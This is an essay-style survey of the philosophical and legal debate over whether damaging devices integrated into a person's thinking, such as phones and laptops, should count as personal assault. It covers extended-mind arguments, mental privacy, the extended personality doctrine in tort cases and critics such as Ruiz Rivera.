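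A more basic problem is that most stored data fails their own criterion. A phone number stored on a server in another country is no more part of anyone's memory than one stored on a SIM card. The same goes for old photographs and last year's emails. A document can meet the criterion while someone is drafting it online. A back-up seems the least likely to meet it, since its purpose is to sit unchanged until something goes wrong. If a hacker deletes the back-up and leaves the laptop alone, the owner goes on thinking as before and may not notice for months.

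Carter and Palermos could say that the back-up preserves an integrated system, and that destroying it removes the owner's means of recovery. That is a good reason to punish the hacker severely. But if a patient has blood stored before an operation, someone who destroys it endangers him without yet physically attacking him. The back-up is a similar kind of spare. Losing it makes a later attack on the laptop worse, because the damage becomes permanent.

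### People who cannot do without their phones

Carter and Palermos's strongest evidence that something important is at stake when a device is damaged comes from people with brain damage or dementia who use phones and social media in place of memory. They mention Thomas Dixon, who uses Twitter to keep track of his life because he lost much of his memory for events when a car hit him. They also mention Ricky Dean, who has neither short-term nor long-term memory because his brain was starved of oxygen shortly after birth. Carter and Palermos know that most readers would get over the loss of a laptop, but they argue that technology supports the personal autonomy of people like Dixon and Dean to a degree that few others can appreciate.

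This is surely right about the stakes. Wiping Dixon's account would take away years of his past, and calling that property damage seems inadequate. Yet the feedback-loop criterion may not cover him. If he records an event and looks it up a week later, it is as doubtful that he meets the criterion as it is for Otto. A reminder to brush one's teeth works like a shopping list. A healthy student sketching an essay on a borrowed laptop easily meets the criterion, but would lose only an evening's work if the laptop were wiped.

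So the criterion can exclude people with the most to lose, even though it includes others with little to lose. One remedy is to loosen the criterion, but that risks the cognitive bloat that Palermos designed it to avoid. Another is to punish damage more heavily when the victim depends on the thing damaged, without relying on a theory of mind. Taking a wheelchair from someone who can't walk is much worse than taking a bicycle of the same price, and we can explain why without deciding whether the wheelchair is part of her.

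### How the English offences are graded

Danaher's analysis is useful here because it sets out a ladder of offences against the person, with the least serious at the top of this table:

| Offence | What the offender does | Where the body comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | makes someone expect immediate unlawful force | no contact or injury required |
| Battery | applies unlawful force to someone | contact, but no injury required |
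| Assault occasioning actual bodily harm | commits an assault or battery that causes bodily harm | harm to the body |
| Malicious wounding or grievous bodily harm | unlawfully and maliciously wounds someone or inflicts serious harm | broken skin, or harm such as broken bones |
| Intentional wounding or grievous bodily harm | does so with intent | the same injuries |

The three most serious offences all require harm to the body, even if only to the brain. Danaher writes that they explicitly require force against the body, which is slightly too strong, as the case of the silent telephone calls showed. He finds the wording of assault and battery more ambiguous, though lawyers usually take these offences to concern the body too. Extended assault would therefore fit most easily among the least serious offences.

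Treating damage to a device as personal assault would make the least difference to penalties for minor offences. By Quigley and Ayihongbe's account, the lowest levels of criminal damage and common assault carried the same maximum penalty, a fine of 125 to 175 per cent of the offender's weekly income. The penalties differed more for serious offences. Significant criminal damage could bring 12 weeks in custody, while the second-lowest category of assault occasioning actual bodily harm could bring 51. A prosecutor who wanted the longer sentence for a wrecked laptop would have to show bodily harm by persuading a court that the laptop was part of a body.

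Civil law might offer victims more. Compensation for damaged goods normally covers repair or replacement, plus losses such as the cost of hiring a substitute. Compensation for personal injury can also cover suffering and the loss of things the victim used to be able to do. That would come much closer to what Dixon had lost than the price of a new phone would. But Quigley and Ayihongbe also point to a difficulty. In *R v Bentham*, where a robber had pretended that his fingers were a gun, the House of Lords held that nobody can possess something that is not separate from himself. If a laptop became part of its user, it is unclear how he could still own or sell it.

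Danaher's worry about pen and paper is easiest to assess when the paper is lying on a desk. Snatching a pen from someone's hand may already be battery under the extended personality doctrine, which can treat interference with things closely connected to the body as interference with the person. Taking a sheet of half-finished sums from a desk while its owner looks away involves no such contact, so only the argument for extended assault could make it an assault. By Carter and Palermos's criterion, anyone who did long multiplication at a desk was in a dense feedback loop, so the number of possible assaults was already large before computers. Carter and Palermos, however, think such loops were exceedingly rare in the seventeenth century, when few people carried quill, ink and paper with them.

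Danaher's suggestion that the law could filter out trivial cases, as it does with bumps on a train, works better for paper than for software. Software companies regularly issue updates that move menus, reset preferences and break shortcuts, sometimes without asking. A clumsy update would cause some of the same disruption to the customised laptop in Carter and Palermos's malware example as a mild virus, and the company knows that many of its customers have customised their software. Courts could say that users accept updates as passengers accept jostling, but they would then have to decide how much change to his own mind a user agrees to when he clicks "accept".

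## Later defences and criticisms, 2022 to 2026

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers devoted one sentence to the idea that interfering with someone's surroundings might be like interfering with the person. Chalmers was blunter in *Reality+* (2022), his book about virtual worlds. He wrote that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing a phone, which people normally think of as theft, is "more akin to assault". Stronge quotes the passage in *The ethics of extension* (2026), along with Chalmers's remark that social and legal norms may need to change "at some point". Chalmers also repeats the philosopher Ned Block's joke that the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers published it but that phones had since made it true. Warburton retells the joke in *Everyday philosophy*.

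Chalmers's example is about theft, whereas Carter and Palermos write about damage. The difference may not matter much, since a stolen phone is as unavailable to its user as a broken one. How the thief gets the phone matters more. A cyclist in London snatched Warburton's from his hand, which may be battery for reasons unrelated to the mind. A better test is a phone taken from a café table while its owner looks away, because it is much less obvious in that case that anyone has been assaulted.

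Chalmers also moves quickly from saying that the phone is part of his mind to saying that it is part of him. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, quotes Clark hesitating over the same step. In 1997 Clark asked whether the self leaks into its surroundings and answered "Yes and No". He included the "No" because, in his view, conscious experience depends on the individual brain. Someone who ties the self to consciousness can accept that the phone is part of Chalmers's mind but deny that the thief did anything to Chalmers himself.

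Also in 2022, Guido Cassinadri questioned whether we need the theory of extended cognition to protect people who depend on devices. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza had argued that extended cognition is morally preferable to embedded cognition because it is more progressive and inclusive. They also argued that it offers better protection. Cassinadri replied that we can treat an outside resource as if it were part of someone's mind when deciding what we owe that person, without claiming that it really is. He was answering Farina and Lavazza, not Carter and Palermos, but his reply also applies to damaged devices. Wiping Thomas Dixon's Twitter account is a terrible thing to do to him because he relies on it in place of memory, and a defender of embedded cognition can agree.

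This does not undermine the argument for extended assault, since Carter and Palermos claim only that their conclusion follows if the hypothesis is true. But it does remove one reason for wanting the hypothesis to be true.

### From assault to mental privacy

In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), an essay for general readers, Palermos restated the argument more cautiously than in the 2016 abstract. He called it "highly contentious" to change the law so that damage to some devices counts as assault. He also asked how anyone could decide which devices are extensions of a person, and thought philosophers had to say more about this before anyone considered changing the law.

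By then he was more interested in what information other people can read. He argued that if the extended mind thesis is true, the information in an integrated device may deserve the same treatment as information in the brain. Nobody has been able to inspect the detailed contents of another person's brain, and people may not cope well without that protection. He considered absolute legal protection, which would prevent courts from ordering access, and technical protection, which would have companies build devices that outsiders could not access even with legal authority. He acknowledged that such protection would also lock out investigators trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

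The change of emphasis makes sense, because the argument for extended assault does not cover a spy who only reads what is on someone's phone. In *Cyborg Rights*, published in August 2025, Palermos (2025) therefore separates three concerns. Mental privacy concerns others' access to the contents of a person's mind, mental integrity concerns their manipulation of those contents, and extended personal assault concerns damage to the device. Palermos devotes a chapter to each and labels the one on assault an "Addendum".

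Palermos wants to protect what he calls mental data, meaning dynamic, interconnected information held in applications of integrated devices. He distinguishes it from neural data, the contents of mental activity inside the skull. New Books Network's page on *Cyborg Rights* gives the example of a phone that brings up last year's holiday photographs on the anniversary of the trip, so that they fit in with what the owner is thinking. This example is doubtful by the feedback-loop criterion, since the phone picks the photographs without the owner doing anything.

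The assault chapter goes further than the 2016 paper, in which Carter and Palermos tried to make their case without claiming that persons extend into their devices. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, quotes Palermos as now writing that "if artefacts extend minds, they also extend persons", and that intentionally damaging such extensions "constitutes assault". Capriati adds that Palermos also raises problems for the comparison. Accepting extended personhood allows Palermos to treat harm to part of a faculty as harm to part of a person, but he then has to answer those who, like Harris, think that a mind can extend without its owner extending too.

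*Cyborg Rights* also treats Otto differently. Palermos grants that the notes in Otto's notebook may not be beliefs, because beliefs are dynamic and connected with one another. He still holds that Otto's mind extends into the notebook, since Otto's whole process of encoding, storing and retrieving information runs through it. This would help the argument cover a device that someone destroys between uses, because such a process lasts for weeks. But a shopper also encodes, stores and retrieves information with a list. If writing on Monday and reading on Friday are part of one continuous process for Otto, Palermos needs to explain why they aren't for the shopper.

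A right to mental integrity would make the category of extended assault less necessary. In the 2016 paper's example, malware ruins a customised laptop and so alters the contents of its owner's extended mind. This would violate his mental integrity whether or not it was also assault. The assault category would matter mainly when someone destroys a device outright, and even then, deleting the owner's mental data could be said to alter it.

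### Reading a phone and reading a mind

Palermos supports his case for mental privacy by arguing that if mind-reading disturbs us, other people's access to our devices should disturb us more. In May 2023 researchers used brain scans and AI to work out the gist of what people were thinking. That procedure is long and needs the subject's consent, while someone who gets into a smartphone may find years of memories in full detail.

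Capriati argues that our thoughts and the data on our phones are plainly different kinds of thing. As evidence, he says that most of us would find it worse to have someone read our thoughts than our phones. He doesn't think usefulness explains the difference. He imagines a walker on a mountain in the freezing dark, with a hazy memory of the way down and a phone that has recorded every step of the climb. The walker would surely rather lose the memory than the phone. Capriati suggests that we value thoughts partly because nobody can put them fully into words, whereas the data on a phone is already in words, pictures or sound, which is why it can move from one device to another. He also doubts that manipulating someone's mind through a device should have the same legal consequences as doing so through torture.

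Palermos has a good answer to the point about words. Someone who has memorised a poem or a door code already has it in words or digits and could pass it on exactly, yet reading it from their brain would still be mind-reading. So something can be easy to put into words and still be part of the mind, although this ease may explain why we guard some thoughts more closely than others.

He could also say that torture is a misleading comparison, because it involves pain and captivity as well as manipulation. He does not need to claim that every interference with a mind is equally grave, since assaults on the body also vary in gravity. A stranger who changes one entry in Otto's notebook might do something comparable to planting one false memory, which is bad but not torture.

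Capriati's appeal to our reactions is harder to dismiss. Palermos could attribute them to habit, and he may be right, since people have lived for centuries with the possibility that others will search their letters and diaries, but never with mind-reading. But Carter and Palermos relied on similar reactions when they asked readers to imagine Neil Harbisson's colours turned upside down, and it would be selective to trust intuitions about the antenna and discount them about the phone. Palermos also writes that outsiders with access to our devices could "introspect" the contents of our minds, which seems too strong. Someone who reads Otto's notebook learns what Otto wrote about the museum, but not how confident he is in the entry.

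### The plate in Fisher's hand

In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* (2026), the legal scholar and philosopher Mala Chatterjee starts from the extended personality doctrine, which American courts already apply to things closely connected to the body. Chatterjee argues that the doctrine should also cover objects integrated with our thinking, because they work with our cognitive systems much as clothing or glasses work with our bodies. Damaging such an object would then be a bodily violation similar to battery.

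Justice Greenhill (1967), in *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc*, explained the existing doctrine for the Texas Supreme Court. Emmit Fisher, a mathematician at NASA, was queuing for a buffet lunch at a Houston hotel when the manager of its club snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club could not serve a Black man. Nobody touched Fisher's body, and he did not testify that he feared injury. A jury awarded him $400 for the humiliation and $500 in punitive damages, but the trial judge found for the hotel and an appeal court agreed. The Texas Supreme Court awarded Fisher the full $900. Greenhill held that snatching the plate was battery because the wrong lies in the affront to a person's dignity and not in physical harm.

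The legal authorities that Greenhill quotes don't quite require the object to be touching the person. One protects things "in contact or connected with" the person, and another protects anything so connected with the body that people customarily regard it as part of the person. In practice, the victims in these cases are nearly always holding, wearing or sitting in the object. In *Picard v. Barry Pontiac-Buick, Inc* (1995), Victorie Picard photographed an employee at a car dealer's repair shop, and he put his finger on the camera in her hand. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld the judgment for assault and battery but ordered a new trial on damages.

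Florida has gone furthest in treating contact with an object as contact with a person. In *Clark v. State*, a criminal case decided by the state's highest court in 2001, a man had driven his truck into an occupied vehicle. The court declined to set a general rule about vehicles and left the jury to decide whether this one was closely enough connected to the person inside. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (2002) later described evidence that the truck struck at 25 to 30 miles an hour and spun the victim around. The case extends the idea of contact with a person well beyond a dinner plate, though the victim was still inside the vehicle.

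So the doctrine might help someone whose laptop an attacker smashes while she is typing, and it would help Warburton against his cyclist, even if he had been holding a friend's phone he had never used. To cover a laptop on an empty desk, or an account that a hacker corrupts from another country, Chatterjee has to replace physical connection with functional integration. She defends that kind of change more generally in *A Functionalist Theory of Legal Persons* (2024), arguing that the law should define persons by functional structures instead of natural or material ones, and that personal rights should depart much further from the boundaries of the body.

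Fisher's case is an awkward precedent for this. His plate held his lunch but did not aid his faculties, and the manager wronged him by humiliating him in front of his colleagues. A hacker on the other side of the world who has never heard of his victim seems to cause great harm without offering any personal insult. Chatterjee can reply that canes are among the doctrine's standard examples, and that a cane matters because of what it does for its user, but the doctrine equally protects a newspaper in someone's hand.

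The reference to custom may suit her proposal better. If people come to regard their phones as parts of themselves, a court could treat the phones that way without deciding where the mind ends. Her proposal would then depend more on changing attitudes than on Clark and Chalmers's argument.

She also wants courts to treat taking information from such objects as akin to coercion, compelled speech or self-incrimination. That could protect suspects more than *Riley* did, because a warrant lets police search a phone's data but doesn't let them make a suspect testify against himself.

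### A shove and a manuscript

The most direct reply to Carter and Palermos is Ruiz Rivera's (2026) *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*. He concludes that the hypothesis of extended cognition gains no advantage over its rivals from its fit with our ethical and legal judgements about devices.

Ruiz Rivera begins with the feedback-loop criterion, which Palermos uses to prevent cognitive bloat. He argues that it leads to bloat in a way that earlier critics overlooked, and that it conflicts with the common assumption that some cognitive processes are wholly internal and neural. A student doing mental arithmetic with her eyes shut illustrates how both results could follow. Her brain continuously adjusts her heartbeat and breathing, and the resulting changes in her blood affect her brain. If continuous mutual influence during the task is enough, her heart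 and lungs are parts of the calculation, and no one does arithmetic with the brain alone. Her chair might also count, since she and the cushion keep pressing against each other as she shifts her weight.

Palermos could answer that the influence has to serve the task. His Cardiff essay limits the criterion to artefacts we use to complete mental tasks, and nobody uses a chair to multiply. This excludes the chair and perhaps the heart. But then mutual influence is no longer sufficient, because someone must first judge which influences are part of the thinking and which only sustain the thinker. Defenders of embedded cognition would put the laptop's influence in or near the second group, so the criterion would not settle the dispute it was meant to settle. Palermos might instead make the large claim that no cognitive process is wholly neural.

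Ruiz Rivera doesn't think these objections defeat extended cognition altogether, so he asks what extended personal assault would add to ethics. He argues that either "assault" is merely a new word that follows from the hypothesis, or the idea rests on the mistaken belief that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage.

That would be a mistake, because property damage is not always a lesser wrong than battery. If someone pushes past a novelist in a corridor, roughly enough for it to be battery, she may have forgotten it by the evening. If someone else burns the only manuscript of the book she has spent thirty years writing, the offence is against her property, yet she would rather be shoved many times than lose the manuscript. In alleging bioprejudice in Harbisson's case, Carter and Palermos seem to assume that property damage must be the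 lesser wrong. If the manuscript was finished and lying in a drawer, it would also fail the feedback-loop criterion, so their theory would not count its destruction as assault.

Carter and Palermos could fairly object that this compares a trivial assault with a catastrophic loss of property. To make the losses equal, suppose that one composer has a finished symphony in her head and has never written it down, while another has the only score of his on paper and can no longer remember it. One attacker slips her a painless drug that erases exactly that memory, and another burns his score. Both composers lose a symphony, but many people will feel that the drugging is worse. Carter and Palermos would presumably call this feeling bioprejudice if the score was integrated with the second composer's thinking. A simpler explanation is that the attacker put a drug into her body without her consent.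 Any extra wrong in the drugging also seems small compared with the loss of the symphony, which the ordinary right against property damage already covers.

The remaining criticism is that calling the damage assault only relabels it. Stealing a farmer's sheep would be no worse if they turned out to be goats, and wrecking a laptop may likewise be no worse for being classed as assault. Six years before Carter and Palermos published their argument, Ramachandran (2010) asked in *Assault and Battery on Property* what we gain by calling an iPhone an "exobrain" rather than a very important piece of property. She answered that such language can help us notice and remedy injuries that we underrate, but may also entrench a narrow idea of the body and of which injuries count. A label can therefore be useful without adding a moral reason. The danger she describes is real for the novelist, whose loss might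 seem less serious if people learned to reserve their strongest condemnation for assault.

Calling the damage "assault" might have further consequences, because rights over the body and rights over property differ in more than strength. Suppose a library catches fire, and a man grabs the laptop on which a stranger is writing an essay and smashes a window with it to let everyone out. Most people would allow this if he paid for the laptop afterwards. Far fewer would allow a doctor to take the stranger's blood by force to save a life, even though the body replaces lost blood. If the laptop were part of the stranger, breaking it should seem more like taking the blood. To most people it probably won't, so the word "assault" seems to give the wrong answer in cases where it would make a practical difference.

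Ruiz Rivera's last objection is that the extended mind framework cannot reliably ground legal protections. Vagueness alone would not show this, since the Florida jury also had to make a vague judgment about whether a car was "sufficiently closely connected" to the person inside it. But those jurors could rely on the speed of the truck and what happened to the victim. A jury applying the feedback-loop criterion would need to know how each owner had been using their laptop, and would then have to choose between two theories of the mind that may fit the evidence equally well. If a law protected Dixon's phone because of the extended mind hypothesis, it would also lose its justification if philosophers gave the hypothesis up, even though Dixon would need his phone just as much.
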